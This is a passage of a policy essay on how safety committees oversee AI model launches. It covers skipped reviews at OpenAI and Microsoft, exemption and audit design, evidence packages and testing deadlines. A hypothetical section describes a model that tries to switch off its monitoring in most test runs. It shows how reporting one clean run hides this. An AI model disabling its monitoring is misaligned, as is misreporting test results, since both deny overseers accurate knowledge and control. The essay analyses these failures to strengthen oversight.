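Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April, described this case to the New York Times in June 2024 (Roose, 2024). In 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He said that the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version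 more widely. His account was partly second-hand, and he wasn't under oath.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied it and said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's version of the story still carries this denial. After publication, Shaw reversed himself, saying that Microsoft had done "more research" and found that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it gave approval later. Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit this unless it was true, so Shaw's second statement is probably the best evidence in the case.

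Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team and left in 2024, testified under oath in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the DSB evaluated it, TechCrunch reported. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's own AI company. In 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman had answered Kokotajlo and other critics by saying the company was proud of its safety record. Both points may be fair, but neither addresses the charge that this test skipped its review.

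It is less clear who was at fault. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, writes that Altman allowed the test and didn't tell the directors about the breach (Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*). Kokotajlo and Campbell both describe it as something Microsoft did. OpenAI's leadership may have known in advance or found out with everybody else.

The dates are also uncertain. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, points to a complaint about a rude and argumentative Bing chatbot that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on November 23, 2022. The complaint doesn't show which model the user was talking to, and apparently Microsoft's spokesman couldn't easily find out which models the Indian tests had used. If Microsoft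 had kept a list of its tests and the model used in each, Shaw could have checked it before issuing the denial.

Even the name of the reviewing body is a little confusing. Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. But Microsoft (2023) wrote in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that it and OpenAI had established the DSB's processes in 2021. Both statements can be true if the body changed its form or name, but a product team planning a test in 2022 may not have known whom to ask.

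### The claim that a model was exempt

The main source for the third case is the video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, which the jury also saw on May 6, 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

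Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what each man told her, but weaker evidence of what Kwon had told Altman, because she was not describing a conversation between the two. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon or relied on another lawyer. When Altman testified the following week, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he replied that this would be "a better question for them".

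Peters doesn't name the model, but Zvi, again following Hagey, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In this version, too, the company's head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. Sutskever gave the board screenshots about a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB, and later testified that they came from Murati. So the model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. But the deposition, the screenshots and perhaps the newspaper account all seem to go back to Murati, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) doesn't add another, because it relies on The Verge's report.

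The published accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Zvi refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board" and calls it "not crazy", which suggests that the model skipped review. Murati swore that she sent it through review. Her account is better evidence because she was describing her own action under oath, while Zvi was commenting on someone else's reporting. He may have meant a decision that Murati later overturned. A dated DSB record would settle the question.

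Press accounts sometimes run this episode together with the India test. The India test took place in 2022 with an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft has admitted that there was no prior review. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute came later, at OpenAI itself, and if Murati is right it ended with a review. (A further allegation, that Altman told the board the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one, appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.)

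### Was ChatGPT too minor to mention?

OpenAI has a reasonable defence in the ChatGPT case. Its staff thought of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and few people, if any, foresaw how popular it would be. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, points out that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available to software developers since March 2022. On this view, the company had only added a chat interface to an existing model, and a board that meets a few times a year doesn't need to be told about that kind of change.

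It would be unfair to judge management's silence about ChatGPT by the product's later success. OpenAI (2025), its April 2025 reply to Musk's suit, said that ChatGPT had attracted attention and users "on an unprecedented scale", but nobody knew that on November 29, 2022, the day before the launch. The silence would be hard to explain if management regularly told the directors about smaller product decisions at the time, but Toner's remark about being used to it suggests that it was part of a general habit of telling them about almost no products.

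Some of the relevant facts were known before the launch, though. OpenAI had trained the model further to hold conversations and was about to offer it free to the general public. Developers could already build similar things, but most of the people about to use ChatGPT were not developers. A rule that sent a launch to the committee whenever a new kind of user would get access would have caught this one, and nobody would have needed to forecast how popular ChatGPT would become.

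A trigger based on importance would probably have missed it. The SSC's briefings cover "major model releases", and an honest executive in November 2022 could have decided that ChatGPT was not one. Such judgements fail more often than one might expect, simply because there are so many of them. Suppose that a company makes thirty launches a quarter that its executives consider minor, and that they are right about each with a probability of 98%. The chance that at least one of the thirty turns out to be important is

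1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

So these executives would surprise their committee almost every second quarter without hiding anything.

The defence is also better at explaining why ChatGPT had no full review than why the directors heard nothing. A review takes the staff and the committee days, and may well have been unnecessary for a modest preview. It would have taken one email to tell the directors that the company was about to release a chat version of GPT-3.5 to the public and expected little interest, and a director who disagreed could at least have replied.

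### Writing the review trigger

Microsoft described the DSB's trigger to the British government as a set of capability thresholds, which the two companies had defined together, for reviewing models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Capability is a sensible test because a stronger model can do more harm, but using it alone has two weaknesses. Somebody has to measure the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a model that is no stronger than its predecessor may still reach far more people.

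The next table compares three possible triggers, judged only on what people could have known before each launch.

| Launch | "Major model release" | Capability threshold | New model or new kind of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Probably missed, since staff expected little interest | Probably missed, if it was no stronger than the model developers already had | Caught |
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Arguable, since the test was small | Probably caught, if anyone had measured the model | Caught |
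| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Probably caught | Arguable, since it was the successor to a reviewed model | Caught |

A trigger of the last kind could require a review before any of these events:

1. Anyone outside the company uses a new or retrained model, apart from people who are testing it for the review itself.
2. A reviewed model becomes available to a new kind of user, such as the general public.
3. A reviewed model gains a new ability to act, such as internet access, or loses a safeguard.
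4. A partner does any of these things with the company's model.

The first item should apply whatever the company calls the event. If "tests" and "previews" are exempt, teams will launch more of them, perhaps without meaning to avoid review. A company that also wants a review before its own staff use a new model can add that as a fifth item. The partner's launches will count only if the contract between the companies covers them and the partner reports them. Otherwise, a launch like the India test could happen without appearing in any of the developer's records.

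This trigger may catch too much. A large developer may change its models every few days, and a committee that has to review every change will either slow the company down or stop reading carefully. Careless review is probably worse than delay, because the reviews would still look complete on paper.

One solution is to have two triggers, a low one for notifying the committee and a higher one for committee review. Staff would give every event on the list a line in a weekly notice, stating the model, the users, the date and why they think it is or isn't serious. An internal panel would review every event, and the committee would review those above the capability threshold, plus any others it picked from the notice. Under this system, the directors would have seen a line about ChatGPT in November 2022 and could have decided for themselves whether to review it.

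### Who may grant an exemption

Any workable trigger will sometimes catch a launch that needs no review, so someone must be able to exempt it. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute shows what can go wrong if the rules don't make clear who that is. According to Murati, the chief executive told her that the legal department had decided whether the launch needed review.

A lawyer may be the right person to interpret a rule, but deciding that the rule doesn't cover a model has the same practical effect as waiving it. Both decisions should therefore require the same approval and the same record. Otherwise, people who want to avoid a review will ask for an interpretation instead of an exemption.

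The safest choice is to give the power to exempt launches to the committee's chair and one named deputy, so that executives can't exempt their own. But outside directors may be hard to reach on the afternoon before a launch. To reduce urgent requests, the chair could approve some narrow classes of change in advance, such as corrections to a model's spelling in one language. A company could instead give the power to its general counsel, which would be faster. However, a general counsel usually reports to the chief executive, so the committee should get a copy of every exemption on the same day and be able to cancel it.

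Whoever holds the power should put each exemption in writing and send it directly to both the launch team and the committee. It needs to state:

- the exact version of the model and the users it covers
- the part of the trigger that would otherwise apply, and the reason for the exemption
- the name of the person granting it, with the date and time
- the date on which it expires.

Someone else's email saying that "legal is fine with this" doesn't count, even if it is true. Murati discovered the mismatch by checking with the person who had supposedly made the decision. Requiring the exemption to come from that person makes her check part of every launch. It also protects an executive who reports a decision accurately. If Kwon had really exempted the model, Altman could have ended the disagreement by showing a note from him.

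Murati was unusually well placed to make this check because she was one of the company's most senior executives, could speak to Kwon directly, and had the authority to send the model to the DSB anyway. A junior release manager who hears from the chief executive that the lawyers have cleared a launch will probably not call the general counsel to make sure. The software that releases models should therefore block any launch that lacks a review or exemption number. Engineers will need to be able to override the block in an emergency, such as when they must replace a malfunctioning model, but each override should automatically alert the committee.

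### Comparing deployments with reviews

Even with a good trigger and written exemptions, some launches will go unreviewed. To find them, somebody has to compare the list of what the company deployed with the list of what it reviewed. That person shouldn't report to the executives responsible for launches, and the list of deployments should come from the systems that run the models. If product teams write the list, they will leave out the launches they forgot to tell the committee about, and the comparison won't find them.

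In a hypothetical quarter, the system logs show 40 deployments covered by the trigger. The company's internal panel did most of the reviews, since no board committee could handle so many. Deployments are matched to reviews by model version rather than product name, because one product may use several models in a quarter. Of the 40 deployments, 34 have a review, 3 have an exemption on file and 3 have neither, which leaves 7.5% unexplained.

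The next step is to check the dates and signatures. One of the 34 reviews is dated nine days after users got access. The India test would have shown the same problem, because the DSB approved it later, and counting approvals without checking their dates would have missed it. One of the three exemptions is an email from a product manager reporting what a lawyer had said on the phone, which isn't a valid exemption even if the report is accurate.

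| | First count | After checking dates and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before launch | 34 | 33 |
| Valid exemption | 3 | 2 |
| Needs an explanation | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Somebody then has to ask about the three deployments with no record. Suppose the first was an old model under a new version number. It needed no review, and the company only needs to correct the log. The second was a partner's trial with 2,000 users, which the team had not thought of as a launch. The company should suspend the trial until the panel has reviewed it, and should tell its teams and partners that trials count as launches. In the third case, the launch manager says a senior executive told her the model was exempt. The committee's chair should ask the person who supposedly granted the exemption, as Murati did, before discussing it with the executive.

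The committee should see the five cases themselves and not just a compliance rate of 87.5%, because which models are on the list matters more than the percentage. Three unexplained spelling corrections are a nuisance, but one unexplained launch of the company's most capable model is an emergency, even if the other 39 deployments are in order.

It might seem enough to check a sample, as auditors often do. If the checker picks 10 of the 40 deployments at random, the chance of missing all three of those without a record is

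(30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 41%.

If there is only one such launch among the 40, a random sample of ten misses it 75% of the time. A computer can match version numbers for all 40 as quickly as for ten, so sampling saves no time there. Sampling makes more sense for slower work, such as reading the reviews to judge their quality.

A more serious problem is a deployment that isn't in the company's logs, perhaps because it ran on a partner's computers. The checker can look for these with a second list from other sources, such as partners' bills, public announcements and users' complaints. Suppose the logs contain 40 deployments and the second list contains 20, of which 18 are also in the logs. The logs then seem to capture about 90% of deployments, so the true total is roughly 40 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44. The two lists together contain 42, which suggests that about two more are missing from both.

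This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change a deployment's chance of being on the other. A quiet test is likely to be missing from both, so the real number may well be higher. Complaints are still worth including because they can reveal such tests. The post from India was on a public forum in November 2022, and if Kokotajlo is right, the DSB learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour.

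If launches are spread evenly, a quarterly comparison will find an unreviewed model after it has been in use for about six and a half weeks on average. A company should run the comparison daily for its most capable models, which is easy once both lists are machine-readable. The committee also needs to track the number of exemptions. If it rises from three a quarter to twelve, either the trigger covers too many harmless changes or somebody has found that an exemption is easier to get than a review.

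## Checking the evidence for omissions and misleading summaries

In December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman reportedly told the board that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" features of the model. Helen Toner asked to see the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one.

The story appears in Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, and in an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Ronan Farrow, one of the two reporters on the investigation, wrote that the DSB had not approved the most controversial features. The two accounts are consistent, but both probably come from Toner and the papers she received, so they support each other less than they seem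 to.

IBTimes UK says that Altman disputes or doesn't recall several events in The New Yorker's report, but not whether this is one of them. He replied to the coverage in an April 11 blog post in which, according to AI Directory, he admitted to mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 board dispute. OpenAI had given Toner a more general answer in 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it said an independent review had found that Altman's dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners. That finding is about the board's reasons for dismissing him, so it doesn't settle whether the DSB had approved the features. It also doesn't mention Altman's statements to the directors.

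Altman may have made an honest mistake, though the directors would have been just as misinformed. A product manager could have told him that approval was certain, or he could have taken one approval to cover all three features.

Toner's check took one request, and it worked because she asked for the panel's own documents rather than a fuller explanation from Altman. She later said that he "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern (also reported by Fortune). She also accused him of misleading the board about how many formal safety processes OpenAI had, which she said left directors unable to tell how well those processes were working (quoted in Fast Company Middle East). These are allegations by someone who voted to dismiss him, but a committee can adopt her method without deciding who was right. Any briefing that mentions an approval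 should include the approval itself, with its date, conditions and the exact features it covers.

Summaries can also overstate what was approved without anyone meaning to deceive. According to Gizmodo's summary of The New Yorker's report, Altman told the board that the panel had approved GPT-4. In the more detailed accounts, he was referring to particular features. A safety committee that reads "the panel has approved the model" should check whether the panel considered the whole model.

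### Google's edited risk assessment

In March 2023 two reviewers at Google assessed Bard, the chatbot the company hoped would compete with ChatGPT, and recommended blocking its release. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, cites two people familiar with the process who said that Jen Gennai, the director of the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

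Gennai gave the Times a different explanation. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Bloomberg had reported that she overruled the evaluation, and she told its reporters that the decision was not hers alone. In Insurance Journal's copy of the Bloomberg story, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the expanded list to senior product, research and business executives, who approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

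The accusation and the explanation can both be true, because a list of risks can get longer while each risk on it is made to sound milder. Gennai also doesn't appear to deny that she removed the recommendation, but says it didn't belong there.

She may have been right about the rule, since it is reasonable to ask reviewers to describe the risks and leave the decision to others. A manager who finds a factual error in a report should also correct it. But if the senior leaders saw only the expanded version, they did not learn that the two people assigned to examine Bard thought it wasn't ready. They probably knew that Bard had critics, but general complaints are easier to dismiss than a formal recommendation. In February an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

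Google could have avoided the argument by sending the leaders the reviewers' text unchanged, with Gennai's corrections beside it under her name. The leaders could still have approved the launch, knowing whose judgement they were rejecting.

A final report can also omit a change in the pass mark. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that a product might need a score of only 80 or 85% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, though child safety still required 100%. Lowering the mark may have been sensible for an experimental product, but a committee told that a product passed on fairness with 85% needs to know whether the same score would have failed a month earlier, and who changed the standard.

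### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, with seven people on each, after engineers' doubts failed to change senior managers' decisions. Official inquiries into both losses had the documents and could question the people involved, and nobody has been able to investigate an AI developer as thoroughly.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly in the very cold weather forecast. The company's written recommendation was not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in its flight experience. Managers at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a recommendation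 to launch.

The presidential inquiry under William Rogers, which reported in 1986, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. The centre's managers had heard the objections but considered them resolved and did not pass them on. The inquiry criticised their tendency "to contain potentially serious problems" instead of reporting them to higher levels.

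The Rogers inquiry also found an omission in the data. Seven earlier flights had shown heat damage to the O-rings, four of them in mild weather and three in colder weather. Anyone who looked at only those seven could reasonably conclude that temperature made little difference. The inquiry added the undamaged flights:

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 61°F (16°C) or above | 21 | 4 (19%) |
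| Below 61°F | 3 | 3 (100%) |

Three cold flights are a small sample, but the pattern is hard to miss once the table includes the successful flights. Omitting those flights had hidden a danger, which is a reason to give a committee every result, since a report's author may not know which ones will matter.

In Columbia's case, the briefing included the important doubt but did not make it prominent. A large piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing shortly after launch on January 16, 2003, and engineers tried to work out the damage while the crew were in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one of their slides in its August 2003 report. The slide's title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", suggested that the engineers' method tended to overstate the damage. The caveat that the actual impact was "significantly outside of test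 database" appeared in the last lines, in small type. The foam that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch test pieces.

The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it described a threat to the crew's lives. Mission managers concentrated on the conclusion that the shuttle was safe and paid too little attention to the uncertainty behind it. Engineers also made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers had obtained none when Columbia broke up on its return on February 1.

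A rule that a briefing must include every doubt might have saved Challenger, where one sentence about the engineers' advice would have been enough. It would not have helped Columbia, because the doubt was already on the slide. Somebody needed to move it to the top and state plainly what it meant, perhaps by writing, "We have no test data for an impact of this size and can't tell you that the wing is safe."

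The investigators in both inquiries knew in hindsight which of the many concerns at NASA had come true, but a manager reading the same papers beforehand did not. A safety committee will sometimes delay a harmless model over a concern that turns out to be unfounded.

### What a complete package holds

An evidence package can be complete without being long, provided that the members can find anything they ask for. It should contain:

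1. Every run of every test, with its date, the model version, the tools the model had and the result. Runs that staff stopped or discarded belong here too, with the reason. So does the pass mark, with the date on which somebody set it.
2. Tests that staff planned and did not do, and questions they asked without getting an answer. Ethics specialists at Microsoft could not find out what data OpenAI had used for its models, according to three people who spoke to the Times. Microsoft replied that key people had access. A package should record a gap of this kind even if there is a good reason for it.
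3. The limits of the testing, such as how long testers had, whether they tested the version the company will release, and whether the model appeared to recognise that it was in a test.
4. Disagreement among the staff, in their own words and with any recommendation they made, followed by management's answer. If nobody disagreed, the package should state who was asked. Otherwise the committee can't tell agreement from a failure to ask.
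5. The testers' own account of their findings, beside management's summary.
6. A copy of every approval that the summary mentions.

The list of runs should come from the software that runs the tests, since people forget failed attempts or don't think of them as tests. In the hypothetical release with nine break-ins on the first test and fourteen on the retest, the list would include both tests, even if the person writing the summary didn't know about the retest.

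Companies may object that a package like this would be dangerous if it leaked, because it would describe exactly how to get past a model's safeguards. That is a good reason to have members read the most sensitive pages on a secure computer at the company's offices, but not to leave out the result, which a committee can usually understand without knowing the method.

### One clean run out of five

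Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 70% of runs of a certain test, and each attempt raises a warning. One run of the test will be clean 30% of the time. If the team runs it five times, the chance that all five runs raise a warning is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%.

So there is an 83% chance of at least one clean run. A team that can choose which run to report will be able to say truthfully, about five times in six, that the model completed the test without a warning. With nine runs the chance rises to 96%. (The calculation assumes that the result of one run doesn't affect the next.)

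The committee can also work out how much a clean run is worth as evidence. Let it believe at first that this model is equally likely to be the bad one, with warnings in 70% of runs, or a much better one, with warnings in 5%. If the team planned a single run and it was clean, the chance that the model is the better one rises from 50% to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%.

If the team ran the test five times and picked a clean result to report, the better model would almost always have produced at least one, but the bad model would have too, 83% of the time. The chance that the model is the better one is therefore only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.83) ≈ 55%, so the committee has learned almost nothing. If the committee doesn't know about the other four runs, it will think the chance is 76%.

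Reporting all five results together would be far more useful. The bad model produces three or more warnings in five runs 84% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the better model. The company has already paid for the runs, so reporting them all costs very little.

The persuasion model described earlier excludes this kind of selection, because it requires executives to report whatever a test shows. Real test teams can select results without meaning to. If a run fails because a tool crashed or somebody set it up wrongly, the team is right to repeat it. But engineers are likely to look harder for such errors after a bad result than after a good one. If they discard flawed runs only when the results are alarming, the remaining results will be too favourable, even though each decision was reasonable. A team can reduce the problem by writing down, before it starts, what will make a run invalid.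 It should then apply that rule to every run, including those with good results.

### No failures in a hundred trials

Now suppose that testers try 100 times to get instructions for a dangerous attack out of a model, and its safeguards stop every attempt. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the safeguards really fail with probability p, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.95%. At 95% confidence, then, the test is compatible with any failure rate up to about 3%. (There is a handy approximation for tests with no failures, which is to divide three by the number of trials.)

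A failure rate of 3% could be acceptable for a model that a few hundred approved researchers use. If a public model receives a million such requests a day, the same rate could mean about 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The 3% figure also depends on the trials being independent and similar to what real attackers will do, and both assumptions favour the company. If the testers wrote only ten different requests and made small changes to each, the evidence may be closer to ten trials than to 100. Zero failures in ten trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Attackers who keep trying new methods may succeed even more often, and no formula can correct for methods that the testers didn't think of.

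The same caution applies to the invented model's first test, in which nine of thirty break-in attempts succeeded and the danger threshold was twelve. A model whose true success rate was 40%, exactly at the threshold, would succeed nine times or fewer in about 18% of such tests. So calling the model "below the threshold" would have been overconfident even before the engineer repeated the test with better tools.

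Each of these results can sound comforting or frightening without a false word:

| Result | Wording that reassures | Wording that warns | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four warnings in five runs | "The model completed the test without a warning." | "The model repeatedly tried to switch off its monitoring." | "Four of five runs raised a warning. We found no fault in the test." |
| No failures in 100 trials | "The safeguards worked every time." | "The safeguards could fail 30,000 times a day." | "We saw no failures in 100 trials, which allows a rate of up to about 3%. Our staff wrote all the requests." |
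| Nine break-ins, then fourteen | "The model scored below the danger mark in our standard test." | "The model passed the danger mark as soon as it had good tools." | "Nine of thirty attempts succeeded, and fourteen with better tools. The mark is twelve." |

The warnings in the table are also selective. "Could fail 30,000 times a day" is the upper end of a range that includes zero. An author who wanted to stop a launch would have as much reason to choose that wording as an executive has to choose "worked every time". A committee should therefore ask everyone, including the safety staff, for the fuller wording. It is barely longer than the selective versions, and consists mostly of the numbers of trials and a sentence about how the test differed from real use.

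### Who writes the package

It has become harder to tell who at OpenAI brings the evidence together. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice president, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. OpenAI then disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, according to a Financial Times report relayed on August 17 in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

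OpenAI denied the newspaper's report the next day, but the newspaper has not withdrawn it. Constantin (2026) based *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* on that report, later added the denial, and admitted that not asking OpenAI for comment before publishing was a mistake. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Both sides accept that separate leaders now handle the different risks, so the disagreement may partly be about whether a group organized this way is still a team.

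For a safety committee, the name matters less than whether anyone still reads all the results together. Suppose a model falls slightly short of the danger thresholds for both cyberattacks and improving AI systems without human help. The two leaders could each truthfully report that the model is below the threshold. Neither would have to ask whether being close to both thresholds makes the model more dangerous than being close to only one. Either Saachi Jain, the current head of safety, or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could ask, but someone should have a written duty to do so.

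The merger with research also has advantages. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model may hear about a strange result on the day it happens, and researchers are more likely to help them improve a test. But one vice president now oversees both the people who want to finish the model and the people who write about its dangers. If that executive also edits the evidence package, the committee cannot easily tell which doubts were removed.

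A company could have the testers write up their own results and one named editor put their reports in order. The editor would point out where risks might combine, and could ask for changes but not make them. Management would write and sign a separate summary. Before the package goes to the committee, the testers would get a day to read the summary and object in writing if it misrepresents their work. This last step takes little time and would probably have exposed a change like the one at Google before the senior leaders met.

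Testers can also be biased. They may overrate a risk they have spent two years studying or a safeguard they designed. According to Constantin, the preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them. The people who build a safeguard know it best, but someone else should decide how to attack it and report the results. Outside assessors could do this for the most dangerous capabilities.

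### Long papers and the case for summaries

Executives may reply that directors asked for summaries. A part-time committee can't read every test log, and somebody has to decide what is important. There is good evidence that too many documents leave directors badly informed.

After a public inquiry into misconduct in Australian finance, the country's securities regulator, ASIC, examined how the boards of seven large financial companies oversaw risks such as breaches of the law. It interviewed 60 directors and executives and obtained more than 29,000 documents. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) concluded that important information was often "buried in dense, voluminous board packs".

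The papers for a single meeting of a board's risk committee averaged 293 pages, and company averages ranged from 137 to 703. At two minutes a page, 293 pages take almost ten hours to read. One chair told ASIC that directors had recently received 900 pages for a set of board and committee meetings, and that 130 would have been enough to explain the issues.

Besides being long, some reports were arranged in ways that obscured important information. One chief risk officer's report mostly began with the risks rated green, so directors read the good news before the risks that had exceeded their limits. Other reports put important information in appendices, or referred to further papers without making clear how they were connected. ASIC wondered whether the packs existed to inform directors or to "absolve reporters from exercising judgment" about what to leave out, though it didn't accuse anyone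 of deliberately hiding information this way.

A committee can also trust a misleading number because nobody has told it that the number is in doubt. One company measured how well its staff complied with internal controls. Its chief risk officer questioned the measure's accuracy and expected the company to drop it. The chair of the risk committee, whom ASIC interviewed separately, defended the measure and suggested that there was no plan to drop it. An AI safety committee could likewise rely on a test without knowing that the company's engineers no longer trust it.

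ASIC studied seven companies in one industry and did not test whether boards with shorter papers made better decisions. Directors are also more familiar with breaches of financial rules than with the results of a new test on a new model. But finding one important fact in 293 pages is hard outside banking too, and AI test logs can be far longer.

ASIC wrote that informed oversight "does not require that every piece of information be provided to directors". It thought that summaries of long reports might help, but doubted that a maximum page limit would solve the problem. One committee had done better by asking for a report that ranked the risks from most to least severe. ASIC also held directors partly responsible for the information they receive, since they can tell management what they want.

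Directors need a summary, as executives argue, but management's summary alone is not enough. A committee's papers could open with a one-page summary from management and another from the testers, each starting with the most serious risk. The full reports would follow, and all members would read both the summaries and the reports. The logs would be available on request, and a member with the right expertise, such as Christiano on OpenAI's committee, could go through some of them.

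Most of the omissions described here would have fit on those two pages. It takes one line to say that the reviewers recommended against release, or that the DSB approved one of three features.

Members who aren't specialists may not know whom to believe when the two pages disagree, but they will know what to ask about, and they can question a tester and an executive together at a meeting. Defensive writing may be harder to prevent. If testers fear blame for anything they leave out, they will list thirty doubts, and the serious one will be as hard to find as in an appendix. The committee should therefore ask them which single doubt would be most likely to change its decision, and what test would resolve it.

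## Setting deadlines so that papers arrive in time to matter

If papers arrive the night before a vote, there is no time to run a test that could settle a tester's doubt. The committee can ask for more time, but by then engineers, customers and the marketing department may all be expecting a launch. Everyone will see that the committee delayed it, and few will know that the papers came late.

### How one question can cost a month

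Suppose a safety committee meets every 30 days and receives a 400-page package. At two minutes a page, it takes 13 hours and 20 minutes to read. Staff need ten days to answer a serious question, perhaps because they have to rerun a test.

If the papers arrive three days before the meeting, members must read for almost four and a half hours a day on top of their other jobs. Even if a member spots a problem on the first evening, an answer that takes ten days will arrive a week after the meeting. The committee can then approve the release without the answer or delay it 30 days until the next meeting.

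If the papers arrive 14 days before the meeting, members can spread the reading over four days, ask their questions with ten days left and have the answers on the day of the meeting. This schedule leaves no slack, and a second question that depends on the first answer would have to wait a month. Two rounds of questions would need 24 days.

In the three-day case, the minutes will show that the committee postponed a launch by a month, but probably not that sending the same papers eleven days earlier would have avoided the delay. A member with a modest doubt, who would have raised it by email a fortnight earlier, may decide it isn't worth holding everyone up for a month. The minutes should therefore give the date the papers arrived next to any decision to postpone.

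### Compressed testing at OpenAI

The best-documented rush at OpenAI came before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported, in a story the Sun Journal reprinted, that the company's leaders had set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. Testers did the work in one week. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

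A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but accepted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed, booked evaluators in several cities, and agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. Testing also extended beyond that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June, so some of their work came after the launch.

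The most important detail for a committee is that the team, as part of its preparations, warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. Time was limited because the launch date was fixed and the tests ended shortly before it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time much further. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had days for work that used to take months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a new reasoning model, whereas testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of the sources as saying "It's reckless".

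OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*, Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can indeed cut weeks of a team's work to an afternoon, but it mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. TechBriefly reports that some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only two months into testing, and a one-week schedule would leave no time for a discovery like that.

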